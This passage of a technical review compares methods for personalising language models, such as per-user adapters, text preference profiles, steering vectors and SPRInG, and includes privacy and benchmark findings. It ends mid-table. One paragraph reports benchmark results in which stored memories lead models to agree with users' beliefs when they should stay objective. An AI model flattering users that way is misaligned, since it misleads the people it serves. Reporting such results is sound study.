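The people in the main OPPU tests had histories averaging between 56 and 960 items, depending on the task. Tan, Zeng and colleagues also tested less active users, 20 at each level of activity, and the adapters still helped, but by less. Cao, Zhang and colleagues warn that updating a prefix from only one or two examples can be unstable, so they suggest that new users start with the second, history-based prefix alone. This raised ROUGE-1 on paper titles from 0.528 to 0.575 for people the system had never trained on.

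COPE and WASP make up for the shortage by learning from other people. When COPE users comment on 25% of their interactions, each writes about 13 comments in 51 interactions. Ana could manage that, but the shared weights learn from about 3,300 comments across all users. WASP's hypernetwork for product reviews trained on text from nearly 55,000 reviewers, so it needs only a few of Ana's texts to place her among them.

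None of the four designs uses DPO. OPPU, TAP-PER and WASP learn mainly from what users wrote or labelled themselves, and Ana produces far more emails than comparisons. A developer could train an OPPU adapter with DPO, but the evidence for OPPU comes from imitating long histories, so we can infer little from it about an adapter trained on 52 preference pairs.

### Storage and serving

The table assumes two bytes per number, except for WASP, where Xie and colleagues give the total.

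| Design | Numbers trained for one user | Storage per user |
|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 4.2 million | 8.4 MB |
| TAP-PER | 32,768 | 66 KB, plus 8 KB per past record |
| COPE | about 20,000 | about 41 KB |
| WASP | None | 8.7 MB |

TAP-PER's prefix is tiny, but a hundred cached records take up 12.5 times as much space as the prefix. WASP saves no storage compared with OPPU, but it does save computation. Retraining an OPPU adapter on a history of 20,000 tokens took more than 100 times as much computation as a WASP update. At under 9 MB each, a million adapters would fit in 9 TB, so disk space is not a serious obstacle.

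GPU memory is a tighter limit, because a server answering many people at once needs quick access to all their adapters. *Scute* (2026) reports a test with 1,024 users on a single graphics card. With LoRA adapters of 0.34 GB each, a standard serving system met its response-time target for 9% of requests. A system built for adapters of a few megabytes each met it for 82%. Serving separate weights therefore seems practical if they are small. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves more by dropping the adapter partway through a response and finishing with the shared model. This handled up to three times as many requests, with an average relative accuracy loss of 2.9%. The switch could be a problem for Ana if it made her formal email turn chatty before the end.

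### Private text in the weights

An adapter trained on Ana's emails may contain parts of them. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports that adapters trained on random text, which a model can predict only by memorising it, stored 2 to 3.4 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, an OPPU adapter with 4.2 million weights could hold about a megabyte, or more than 150,000 words of plain text. A learned prefix in a very small model stored only 0.19 bits per number. At that rate, TAP-PER's prefix would hold less than a kilobyte, although TAP-PER's cache of past records is also sensitive.

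How much an adapter memorises also depends on how it is trained. Tan, Du and Feng planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data. After imitation training, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. If a library's account number recurs in Ana's emails, her adapter could therefore store almost all of it. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers stored none of the planted numbers, because the model never produced them. The experiment did not cover DPO, but when the chosen response is an email that Ana rewrote, DPO trains directly on her words and probably carries a similar risk to imitation training.

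Stored text can be hard to extract. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, sampled 1,000 texts from each of several fine-tuned models and found almost no copying from the training data in those trained with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50% when each training text appeared 20 times. But their attack started from an empty prompt, and someone who already knows part of an email has a better chance. It is easier to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports attacks that rank a training text above an unseen one up to 77.5% of the time under cautious training settings. Its improved attacks compare the adapted model with the original, which anyone who obtains an adapter for an openly available model can do.

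Keeping the adapter on Ana's laptop would prevent most of this, but the laptop then has to run the language model as well. WASP needs 2.2 GB of memory on top of a 7-billion-parameter model, and Xie and colleagues tested it on server hardware. If the shared model runs on a company's servers instead, Ana's requests still go there, along with any past emails the system retrieves. Training on her own device is not always safe either. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack in which someone tampers with the model and LoRA modules before training and then recovers the private data from the gradients. This attack threatens systems that send training updates to a server more than those that keep everything on one device.

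Deletion is simplest with OPPU, where removing Ana's adapter removes everything the model learned from her, as long as her data wasn't used to train the shared model. With WASP, the operator has to delete both her adapter and her saved state, but the hypernetwork was never trained on her data. TAP-PER also has a cache to erase, and its shared parts may have been trained on her history. In COPE, deleting Ana's embedding leaves the effects of her feedback in the shared weights, and the only sure way to remove them is to retrain the model without her data.

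## The case for leaving the weights alone and storing preferences as text

If an assistant keeps what it knows about Ana in a text file, she can remove any of it by deleting a line. She can also change the note "Emails: short and chatty" to "Emails to libraries: detailed and formal". The assistant can follow the new note in its next draft, whereas an adapter would need new examples and another round of training. Because the weights never change, her feedback cannot cause catastrophic forgetting or likelihood displacement, and emptying the file restores the model's original behaviour.

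Commercial assistants already work roughly this way. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually insert a list of remembered facts and preferences at the start of each conversation. Text also preserves exact details. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) describes a system that learns a small set of vectors for each user. The system outperforms LoRA adapters on two benchmarks but is weak at memorising facts, and the paper suggests that some applications may need an explicit store of facts alongside it.

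### From past drafts to a revised profile

The simplest method is to retrieve past interactions that match the request. The system finds them with an encoder, a small pretrained network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The model then has to infer what Ana liked about the retrieved emails.

A language model reads the interactions in advance and writes the preferences it infers into a profile. The profile takes less room than the emails and is easier for Ana to check.

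To revise the profile, the system gives a model the current version and the latest feedback, and asks for an updated version. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a prompt like this, with an instruction to keep earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicts them. This rule is meant to mirror how deployed assistants favour keeping old entries. Under such a rule, the model would drop the chatty entry if Ana said that libraries want formal emails, but it might well keep the entry if she just rewrote a few emails without comment.

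### Asking, acting and correcting

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a system, PAHF, that learns a user's preferences from nothing and revises them when they change. Its memory consists of short notes, each with a vector for retrieval, and every user has a separate set. A task goes through these steps:

1. The system retrieves the notes closest to the request and extracts whatever bears on it.
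2. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, the system asks the user a question and saves the answer before acting.
3. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
4. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping and, if so, condenses it into a note.
5. The system compares the new note with the most similar old one. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, a language model merges the two and the result replaces the old text. Otherwise the system adds a new note.

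Notes can include conditions. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a user who likes Coke turns out to prefer tea when she is sleepy. Ana's assistant could record that she wants formal emails for libraries without changing its notes on her newsletter.

Questions and corrections deal with different errors. A question helps when the notes don't cover a preference, but an assistant with an outdated note has no cue to ask. Liang and colleagues prove that corrections are then essential. Suppose the assistant chooses between two styles every week for a year, and Ana's preference switches once, in a random week, without her requests revealing it. Any strategy that ignores corrections averages at least 13 mistakes over the 52 weeks. An assistant that starts with the right note and revises it after its first error makes at most one mistake. The proof assumes that a correction always reveals the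 right choice.

The experiments covered household tasks for a simulated robot, with 40 users, and online shopping, with 20. Language models simulated the users, and a program judged the purchases. Liang and colleagues first let the assistants learn each user's preferences, then tested the assistants without feedback. They then changed the preferences, let the assistants learn again and tested them a second time. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each version completed correctly.

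| Version | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the version that could only ask questions did worse on household tasks than a version with no memory, because its notes had made it confident and it rarely asked. Most of the adaptation came from corrections. Adding questions to corrections made no clear difference on household tasks after the change, though it gained 3.4 points in shopping.

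Few real users correct mistakes as reliably as these users did. The household test also reversed each user's preferences systematically, so it cannot show whether PAHF would replace Ana's chatty style while keeping her ban on exclamation marks. This should be easy if each preference has its own note, because an update rewrites only the most similar note. If one note covered both, the rewrite could lose the ban.

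### Updating a numerical estimate

A system can also leave the language model alone and store preferences as numbers. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) does this for summaries of product reviews. Suppose Ana reads such summaries to decide which books to stock. PREFER describes her interests by weights w, which add up to 1, on a fixed set of aspects such as plot or binding. It selects review sentences that match the weights without repeating one another, and an off-the-shelf language model rewrites them as a summary. Ana then rates the summary from 0 to 1.

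Let z be the shares of the aspects in the selected sentences, f her rating and b a running average of her earlier ratings. The new weights minimise

−η(f − b) × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) + KL(w ‖ old w)

where η is the learning rate. This is a step of online mirror descent, a method that follows the latest feedback while penalising distance from the previous estimate. The solution has the same form as the best policy in RLHF:

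new wₖ = old wₖ × exp(η(f − b)zₖ) / (sum of the same product over all aspects)

PREFER then raises any weight below a small minimum to that minimum and rescales the others, so that no aspect disappears for good.

In July, Ana starts to care about binding, because library books get heavy use. Her stored weights are 0.6 for plot, 0.3 for style and 0.1 for binding. She rates one summary 0.2, against her usual 0.6. Its shares are 0.7 for plot, 0.2 for style and 0.1 for binding. The calculation below uses η = 2, chosen for illustration.

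| Aspect | Old weight | Share of summary | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 0.6 | 0.7 | exp(−0.56) = 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Style | 0.3 | 0.2 | exp(−0.16) = 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Binding | 0.1 | 0.1 | exp(−0.08) = 0.92 | 0.13 |

The low rating moves weight away from plot, but more of it goes to style than to binding, because the rating contains no information about what Ana wanted instead. PREFER can learn whether she cares about binding only by showing her sentences about it. In a simulation where the user's interests changed, a version that always chose the highest-scoring sentences recovered poorly, while one that added some randomness to the selection adapted.

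PREFER relies on a pretrained sentence encoder. Before any user interacts with it, PREFER groups sentences from a large collection of reviews into aspects, ten in the main experiments. After that, only the user's weights change.

In simulations with three users, PREFER's average rating near the end was 0.70. Gemma-3-4B, a small language model that chose the sentences itself with recent selections and ratings in its prompt, reached only 0.47. This suggests that a small model needs an explicit estimate of the user's preferences, maintained by the system, as well as a log of past feedback. However, the test favoured PREFER because the simulated ratings came from the same ten aspects it uses. When the ratings came from a separately built set of aspects, updating the weights raised them by only 0.005 on average. In a separate study, 61 people preferred summaries tailored to a given viewing scenario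 over generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, but the study did not test learning from their feedback.

### Steering the model as it writes

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fleet Pilot* that a user's interests and goals can change within days or even hours, so a periodically retrained adapter will often be out of date. Their system, FleetPilot, changes the model's internal activations while it generates text and leaves the weights unchanged.

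To prepare, FleetPilot takes each of Ana's past requests together with the recorded response and runs both through the frozen model under two conditions. In one, the prompt also contains relevant records from her history. In the other, it contains records from other users. The system averages the activations over the words of the response and subtracts:

steering vector = average with Ana's records − average with other users' records

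The request and response are identical in both runs, so the difference should reflect her history, though it may also reflect other differences between the two sets of records, such as their topics. FleetPilot stores two vectors for each interaction, taken from different points within the same layer.

When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past interactions, averages their vectors and adds multiples of the averages to the activations at the same two points. It also keeps retrieved text in the prompt. None of this requires gradient training, although a new email has to go through the preparation before the system can use it for steering.

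FleetPilot achieved a ROUGE-1 score of 0.399 on research abstracts, against 0.377 for the best result with retrieved text alone. When users had only about six records on average, it scored 0.392, against 0.376 for OPPU's per-user adapters. On news headlines from three successive periods, its lead over OPPU was about 0.004 in the first two and 0.022 in the third. These results favour steering when data are scarce, but Du and colleagues did not test changes within hours.

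FleetPilot needs less than 1 MB per user, while the LoRA adapters in the same experiments took 18 MB. But it lacks some advantages of storing preferences as text. Users cannot read a steering vector, and deleting an email is harder than removing a line of text, because the system may have used that email as context when it computed the vectors for other emails.

### Too much history, or too little

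Adding more retrieved records does not always improve accuracy. When Du and colleagues tested how well a model chose web functions for a user, accuracy rose from 60% with no history to 84% with three retrieved records, then fell to 80% with ten. Longer prompts also slow the response, and each request sends personal records to the model's operator again.

A profile is shorter, but Du and colleagues warn that summarising can drop minority or recent preferences. By the end of July, a summary of Ana's year could easily say that she likes chatty emails and omit the few she made formal. Du and colleagues did not test this, but in the COPE experiments a written profile worked better when the prompt also included past interactions, so the profile had probably left out something useful.

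### Preferences in the wrong place

A more serious objection is that models apply stored preferences where they do not belong. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave ten models profiles containing preferences such as a humorous tone, and asked for formal messages to recipients such as a bank loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. Every model could recall all the preferences, but one opened a loan application by greeting a "Financial Wizard". Yoon and colleagues then added an instruction to apply only the preferences that suited the task.

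| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The instruction removed much of the problem with few drawbacks, but a one-in-eight chance of a joke in a loan application is still too high. Notes that state where a preference applies, which the benchmark's preferences do not, might help further. For example, a PAHF-style note could limit Ana's chatty tone to her newsletter. Enabling explicit reasoning made models apply more preferences of both kinds, so it did not solve the problem.

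Memories can also affect answers that should not depend on the user. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models and found a median failure rate of 53% for memories intruding on unrelated topics, and 97% for memories leading a model to agree with the user's beliefs when it should have been objective. They had searched for cases likely to cause failures, so these figures do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. *OP-Bench* (2026), which used synthetic conversations, found that adding memory lowered scores on a test of avoiding excessive personalisation by 26 to 61%. Existing methods of correcting the problem afterwards helped only a little.

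Preferences stored as text can still impair a model's other abilities. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models sometimes answer factual questions to fit a user's history instead of the truth. It proposes a correction at inference that improved accuracy and kept the personalisation. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that stored attributes such as age or occupation changed how four models reasoned about open-ended questions, even when the final answers seemed plausible. Ana could undo such effects by deleting the notes, but she would first have to notice the effects.

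### Whether people want their memories used

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users or automatic judges. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with their memories in the prompt and one without. With an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the instruction encouraged as much personalisation as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A cautious instruction gave memory a slight lead, 43.3% to 40.6%.

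The result also depended on the model. Under the ordinary instruction, people favoured memory with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the answer without it by almost two to one. The study selected pairs in which memory substantially changed the answer, so it provides little evidence about the many requests where memory changes hardly anything. It does show that large, personal changes to an answer are often unwelcome.

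Where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, but GPT-5.2, used as an automatic judge, chose it 67.2% of the time. Experiments that rely on such judges may therefore overstate the value of stored preferences. To address this, the study trained a small statistical model on people's choices, using features such as the relevance of the memories and whether the answer made unjustified assumptions. The model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among new participants, compared with 58.1% for the GPT-5.2 judge. However, its two largest weights were on headings and length, so some of what it learned has little to do with memory. An assistant could use the model to choose between drafts written with and without Ana's notes, but the study did not test this.

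### When to revise a note

A system can also revise its notes too readily. If Ana is in a hurry one day and asks for a blunt email, the assistant should not conclude that she always wants blunt ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, address this with CORE, which decides whether to commit each piece of evidence to the stored profile, defer it or ignore it. The profile holds a probability for each possible value of a preference. When CORE commits evidence, it multiplies these probabilities by exponential factors, much as PREFER does with its weights. CORE applies a clear statement of a lasting change immediately but waits for confirmation of a tentative one.

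On ALOE, a benchmark in which users reveal their preferences over a conversation, CORE scored 82.9% for alignment with the user. MemoryBank, a system with a persistent text memory, scored 72.3%, and a method that retrieves five past entries scored 32.2%. All three used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but CORE first trained it to track preferences and decide when to update them. Without the decisions to commit, defer or ignore, CORE still scored 78.8%, so those decisions account for less than half of its lead over MemoryBank. The training happens once for all users, and Ana's preferences would stay outside the weights.

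## The case for updating selectively and retrieving the rest

An adapter can pick up habits that Ana could not describe, while stored text keeps exact details. Supporters of the fifth view therefore use both. They train the adapter only on interactions that seem to contain something new, store those it fails to learn, and retrieve them when a similar request comes in.

SPRInG, Kim and Kim's system, is the most fully developed version of this idea. Each user has a LoRA adapter and a buffer of up to 50 past interactions, each consisting of a request and the text the user wrote in response, such as a paper's title and its abstract. Like OPPU, SPRInG trains by making the user's texts more likely. It does not use preference pairs, ratings or rejected drafts, so it would learn from the emails and reviews that Ana wrote herself or rewrote before sending.

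### Choosing what to train on

At the end of each period, SPRInG calculates how likely every new text is under the base model, which has no adapter, and under the same model with the user's current adapter. It averages the log-probability over the tokens, so that long texts are not at a disadvantage. The drift score of a text is

S = −(log p_adapter − log p_base) + α log p_base

The part in brackets, including its minus sign, is the novelty term. It is positive when the adapter predicts the text worse than the base model does, which suggests that the adapter has learned patterns that the text does not fit. Garbled text can also score as novel, because an adapter trained on normal writing predicts it badly. The other part, the quality term, therefore lowers the score of any text to which the base model assigns very low probability. Kim and Kim set α to 1.

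Suppose Ana's July batch contains these three texts:

| Text | log p_base | log p_adapter | Novelty | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: formal email to a library | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| B: chatty email to a customer | −2.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| C: garbled text | −6.0 | −6.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 |

Six months of chatty emails have made B easy for the adapter and A slightly harder than it was for the base model. At α = 1, the formal email ranks first and the garbled text last. Without the quality term, the garbled text would rank first.

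The quality term can also work against the purpose of the score. At α = 1, the score equals 2 log p_base − log p_adapter, so the base model's log-probability has twice the weight of the adapter's. Suppose Ana also sends a standard order confirmation, with log-probabilities of −1.0 under the base model and −0.9 under the adapter. It contains nothing new, and the adapter already predicts it better than the base model. Its score is −1.1, which ranks it above the formal email.

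SPRInG ranks the batch and keeps the 30% of texts with the highest scores. It then continues training last period's adapter on only these texts, for two epochs. Because the cutoff is a share of the batch, SPRInG selects 30% of the texts whether Ana's habits all stay the same that month or all change. WASP's surprise trigger, by contrast, can skip an update.

The score also doesn't show whether a change will last. If Ana writes one formal complaint to her landlord in March, it will look much like her first library email in July, because both are well written and unlike what the adapter predicts. Kim and Kim acknowledge that passing changes of topic can produce false drift. They rely on the small number of selected texts, the limited buffer and the check on retrieved texts to limit the damage.

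### Storing and retrieving the remainder

After the update, SPRInG pools the newly selected texts with those already in the buffer, rescores them all with the new adapter, and keeps the 50 with the highest scores. Suppose training has raised the formal email's log-probability under the adapter from −2.3 to −1.6. Its score drops from −1.7 to −2.4, which puts it below an older email that has log-probabilities of −2.1 and −2.2 and a score of −2.0. If space is short, SPRInG discards the formal email, since the adapter can now supply most of what it contained.

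"Retrieving the rest" describes SPRInG only loosely. The 70% of texts that it does not select are neither used to train the adapter nor stored in the buffer. The initial history trains the first adapter but is not stored, because the buffer starts empty. Kim and Kim call the buffer a replay buffer, but SPRInG uses its contents only for retrieval and never trains on them again.

When Ana asks for a new email, SPRInG searches the buffer with BM25, a standard method that scores texts by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. It passes the two best matches through a relevance gate, which drops any match whose score does not exceed a threshold. If neither match passes, the adapted model writes the email from the request alone.

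If at least one match passes, the model calculates every token twice. One run, the parametric path, sees only the request and the draft so far. The other also sees the retrieved texts. Both use Ana's adapter. SPRInG then mixes the two probability distributions:

p_final = λ × p_retrieval + (1 − λ) × p_parametric

It adds the most probable token to the draft and repeats the calculation for the next one. Kim and Kim set λ to 0.5. Suppose the next token is the email's greeting. The parametric path gives "Hi" a probability of 0.6 and "Dear" 0.3. With two library emails in the prompt, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. Equal mixing gives 0.35 for "Hi" and 0.55 for "Dear", so the email begins with "Dear". With λ = 0.1, it would begin with "Hi", because the probabilities would be 0.55 for "Hi" and 0.35 for "Dear".

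On their project page, Kim and Kim call this logit interpolation, but the method averages probabilities, not logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Either path can therefore bring in a word by itself if it assigns that word a high enough probability. Averaging logits would leave the word little chance if the other path gave it a probability near zero.

### How SPRInG compares with other methods

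Kim and Kim tested SPRInG with Gemma-3-4B on the 100 researchers and 100 customers whose drift over time they had measured. The model received only the title when writing an abstract, and the product description, the user's star rating and the user's one-line summary when writing a review. Kim and Kim trained the initial adapter on texts from the first of the five periods. In each later period, they let the methods learn from the earliest 90% of the user's texts and tested them on the remaining 10%.

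These users had written far more than most people. The abstracts came from researchers with over 500 publications and the reviews from customers with over 300 reviews. Half the researchers had an average of about 530 texts available for learning, and the other half had an average of about 1,210.

Two of the rival methods, CAMA and SAR, come from other fields. *Online Continual Learning for Interactive Instruction Following Agents* (Kim, Seo and Choi, 2024) introduced CAMA for simulated household robots. The original method stores the model's past predictions and updates them with a moving average that gives confident new predictions more weight. The version in the SPRInG experiments instead selects new texts on which the model is more confident than it was on average in the previous period, and trains the model on them together with some old texts.

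SAR comes from *Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling* (Seo, Koh and Choi, 2024), which deals mainly with image classification. It favours stored examples that training has rarely used recently. An example used n times counts as n × rᵗ uses after t further steps, where r is below 1, so the system can return to examples it may have forgotten. Kim and Kim's version groups a user's texts into clusters and samples more often from underrepresented ones. Poor results for either version would not show that the original method fails at its intended task.

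The table gives averages over the four test periods.

| Method | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-L | Reviews, ROUGE-1 | Reviews, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.301 | 0.147 | 0.302 | 0.125 |
| Retrieval from the current period | 0.301 | 0.159 | 0.276 | 0.123 |
| OPPU, current period only | 0.319 | 0.153 | 0.307 | 0.125 |
| OPPU, accumulated history | 0.300 | 0.146 | 0.309 | 0.123 |
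| O-LoRA | 0.309 | 0.151 | 0.304 | 0.125 |
| SAR | 0.326 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.124 |
| EWC-LoRA | 0.331 | 0.162 | 0.312 | 0.124 |
| CAMA | 0.337 | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.125 |
| SPRInG | 0.350 | 0.190 | 0.326 | 0.142 |

SPRInG had the highest score in every period on both tasks. On abstracts, it led CAMA by 0.013 in ROUGE-1 and 0.026 in ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-1 lead is less secure than the ROUGE-L lead, because CAMA's ROUGE-1 score had a standard deviation of 0.014 when Kim and Kim repeated the training with three random seeds on 20 users.

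SPRInG also came first with two other models, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. On the Llama model, SPRInG scored 0.398 in ROUGE-1, while OPPU (0.351) and CAMA (0.331) scored below the base model (0.358). In a further test on unfiltered book reviews, SPRInG scored 0.327, OPPU 0.306 and the base model 0.297.

GPT-4o-mini also judged pairs of outputs for a fifth of the users. When swapping the two texts did not change its verdict, it preferred SPRInG to CAMA 63.7% of the time for abstracts and 83.9% for reviews. Counting ties as half a win and including the inconsistent verdicts lowers these figures to 56.1% and 67.6%. The drop implies that roughly half of the comparisons were ties or depended on the order of the texts. The verdicts therefore support the ROUGE results more strongly for reviews than for abstracts.

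SPRInG needs about 6 MB per user for the adapter and 0.3 MB for the buffer. Its main drawback is the time taken by a second calculation for every token. Kim and Kim measured 0.112 seconds per token for abstracts, compared with 0.068 for the base model, or 1.65 times as long. On their graphics card, Ana's assistant would take 22 seconds to write a 200-token email instead of 14. A faster version turns mixing on when the parametric path's next-token predictions become uncertain and off again when they become more certain. It took only 1.15 times as long as the base model, but ROUGE-1 fell from 0.336 to 0.327 in the same test.

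### Whether the score detects drift

SPRInG's lead does not show that the drift score detects changes in a user's preferences. To test the score, Kim and Kim turned off retrieval and trained adapters on different selections of each period's texts.

| Texts used for training | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Reviews, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
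| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |

Selecting texts by score makes hardly any difference for reviews. For abstracts, training on the highest-scoring texts works clearly better than training on the lowest-scoring ones, so the score must measure something useful. But a random 30% of the texts already gives half of the improvement that selection gives over training on everything, because the adapter trains on less text.

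The comparison with training on all the data may also be unfair. The scores for all-data training match those of OPPU with accumulated history to three decimal places on all four measures, which suggests that they come from the same run. That version of OPPU retrains on the old texts in every period, and its ROUGE-1 score fell from 0.319 in the first test period to 0.282 in the fourth. When trained on all the current period's texts and no older ones, OPPU averaged 0.319, only 0.005 below the selective adapter.

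Other results also suggest that the adapters are overtrained. In a test with ten users from each group, the system worked best for researchers with shorter histories when it selected 50% of their texts, and for those with longer histories when it selected 10%. If the periods are equally long, that is about 53 texts per period for the first group and 24 for the second. Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 16 reduced OPPU's score from 0.318 to 0.245, far below the base model's. A developer might get part of the benefit by training for fewer steps, without scoring any texts.

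The results for α are harder to reconcile with drift detection. Kim and Kim varied α from 0, which ranks texts only by novelty, to infinity, which ranks them only by their likelihood under the base model. ROUGE-1 stayed between 0.323 and 0.324 for abstracts and between 0.313 and 0.314 for reviews. At infinity, the ranking doesn't use the adapter, so it can't reflect what the system has already learned about the user, yet the selected texts are equally useful.

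Kim and Kim explain this by the correlation between the two terms. Texts that the base model finds likely also tend to have high novelty scores, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for abstracts and 0.32 for reviews. This is expected because an adapter has the most room to improve on texts that the base model predicts badly, and a large improvement means a low novelty score. Ranking by either term therefore selects many of the same texts, so the experiment cannot separate newness from ordinary fluency.

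Another correlation supports the fluency explanation. The drift score's rank correlation with how badly the current adapter predicts a text is −0.70 for abstracts and −0.34 for reviews, so the texts SPRInG selects as drift are mostly ones its adapter already predicts well. Kim and Kim rightly cite this to show that the score does more than pick out difficult examples, but one would expect the adapter to predict a user's texts badly after a real change in their habits.

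CAMA's result supports the same conclusion. CAMA selects texts on which the model is confident, and scored 0.337 on abstracts, where SPRInG's adapter without retrieval scored 0.324. SAR and EWC-LoRA also did better than that adapter. One plausible explanation is that fluent texts close to the model's own writing change the weights only slightly, while odd texts damage the model. Some of the odd texts are also faulty. One "abstract" in the data is a notice about a magazine series, and one review of a videotape discusses the DVD.

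Selecting texts for novelty may still work. The benchmark does not record when a user's preferences changed, so nobody can check whether the selected texts come from those moments. A better test would introduce a known change, such as Ana's switch to formal emails in July, and count how many of the first formal emails the score selects. It would also include one-off exceptions that the system should ignore.

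### Where the gain from mixing comes from

SPRInG's lead over CAMA comes from what it does while generating text. The table shows the results as Kim and Kim add its parts one at a time.

| Version | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-L | Reviews, ROUGE-1 | Reviews, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.301 | 0.147 | 0.302 | 0.125 |
| With the selective adapter | 0.324 | 0.155 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
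| With mixing as well | 0.351 | 0.191 | 0.319 | 0.143 |
| With the relevance gate as well | 0.350 | 0.190 | 0.326 | 0.142 |

Mixing accounts for more than four fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L for abstracts and all of it for reviews. The gate matters only for reviews, where past texts are often about unrelated products. It lets 92.3% of abstract requests use retrieved text but only 41.4% of review requests. Kim and Kim set the threshold for each task at the upper quartile of its search scores, calculated over all users and periods. A deployed assistant would have to estimate the threshold without data from later periods.

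The choice of texts to keep in the buffer seems less important. For abstracts, with the gate on, keeping the highest-scoring texts gave a ROUGE-1 score of 0.350, against 0.345 for a random choice from the same pool. The difference was larger without the gate (0.351 against 0.335). A buffer of 100 texts did no better than one of 50.

The effect of λ is strange. Kim and Kim compared four settings:

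| Weight on the retrieval path (λ) | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-L | Reviews, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.324 | 0.155 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.334 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.190 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.154 | 0.112 |

Each path alone scores about 0.155 in ROUGE-L on abstracts, but a mixture that gives the retrieval path only 10% of the weight scores 0.187. At that weight, retrieval can change the parametric path's choice between two words only if the parametric path assigns them probabilities that differ by less than about 0.11. A few early changes can alter the rest of a text, but it is surprising that they produce over 90% of the gain in ROUGE-L.

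Stricter gates produced another odd result. In a test with 20 users, Kim and Kim raised the threshold until only 31% of abstract requests used mixing. The adapter alone should have handled the rest, so the scores should have moved towards the adapter's, which were 0.324 in ROUGE-1 and 0.154 in ROUGE-L. Instead, ROUGE-1 fell below the adapter's score, to 0.318, while ROUGE-L stayed well above it, at 0.176. The requests that pass a strict gate are not a random sample, but this can hardly explain why the two scores ended up on opposite sides of the adapter's.

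Kim and Kim do not explain either result. One possibility is that the program that mixes distributions differs in some other way from the one that generates text normally. All the experiments were meant to use, for instance, a penalty that discourages the model from repeating words. If the mixing program applied it less strictly, the output could contain more of the common words that make up long matching sequences, and ROUGE-L would rise even if the retrieved texts contributed nothing. The timing results also look odd, because fewer than half of the review requests should need the second calculation, yet the slowdown for reviews was 1.62 times, almost the same as for abstracts. Running every condition through the same program would show whether a difference between the programs explains these results.

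Of the two examples Kim and Kim print, one supports mixing in retrieved text and the other casts doubt on its benefit. Given a title about lung nodules, the adapter alone wrote an abstract about uterine fibroids, and mixing in retrieved text corrected the subject. In the other example, a review of a porcelain ornament, Kim and Kim credit mixing with adding details such as the red satin ribbon, but those details were already in the request, and the mixed output begins by copying most of the product description word for word. The user's own review also mentions porcelain and a ribbon, so copying can raise the score without making the text more personal.

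Kim and Kim do not test the base model with mixing, so their results do not show how much the adapter adds to mixing. They also do not test CAMA's adapter with the same retrieval and mixing. That combination might match or outperform SPRInG, since without retrieval, CAMA beat the selective adapter on abstracts.

### The test with a swapped user

To test how SPRInG handles a sudden change, Kim and Kim replaced part of a user's history with another user's. The initial period and the first test period came from user A, the next two from a randomly chosen user B, and the last from user A again. They did this for 20 users on the abstract task. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

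| | Period 2 (user B) | Period 3 (user B) | Period 4 (user A again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
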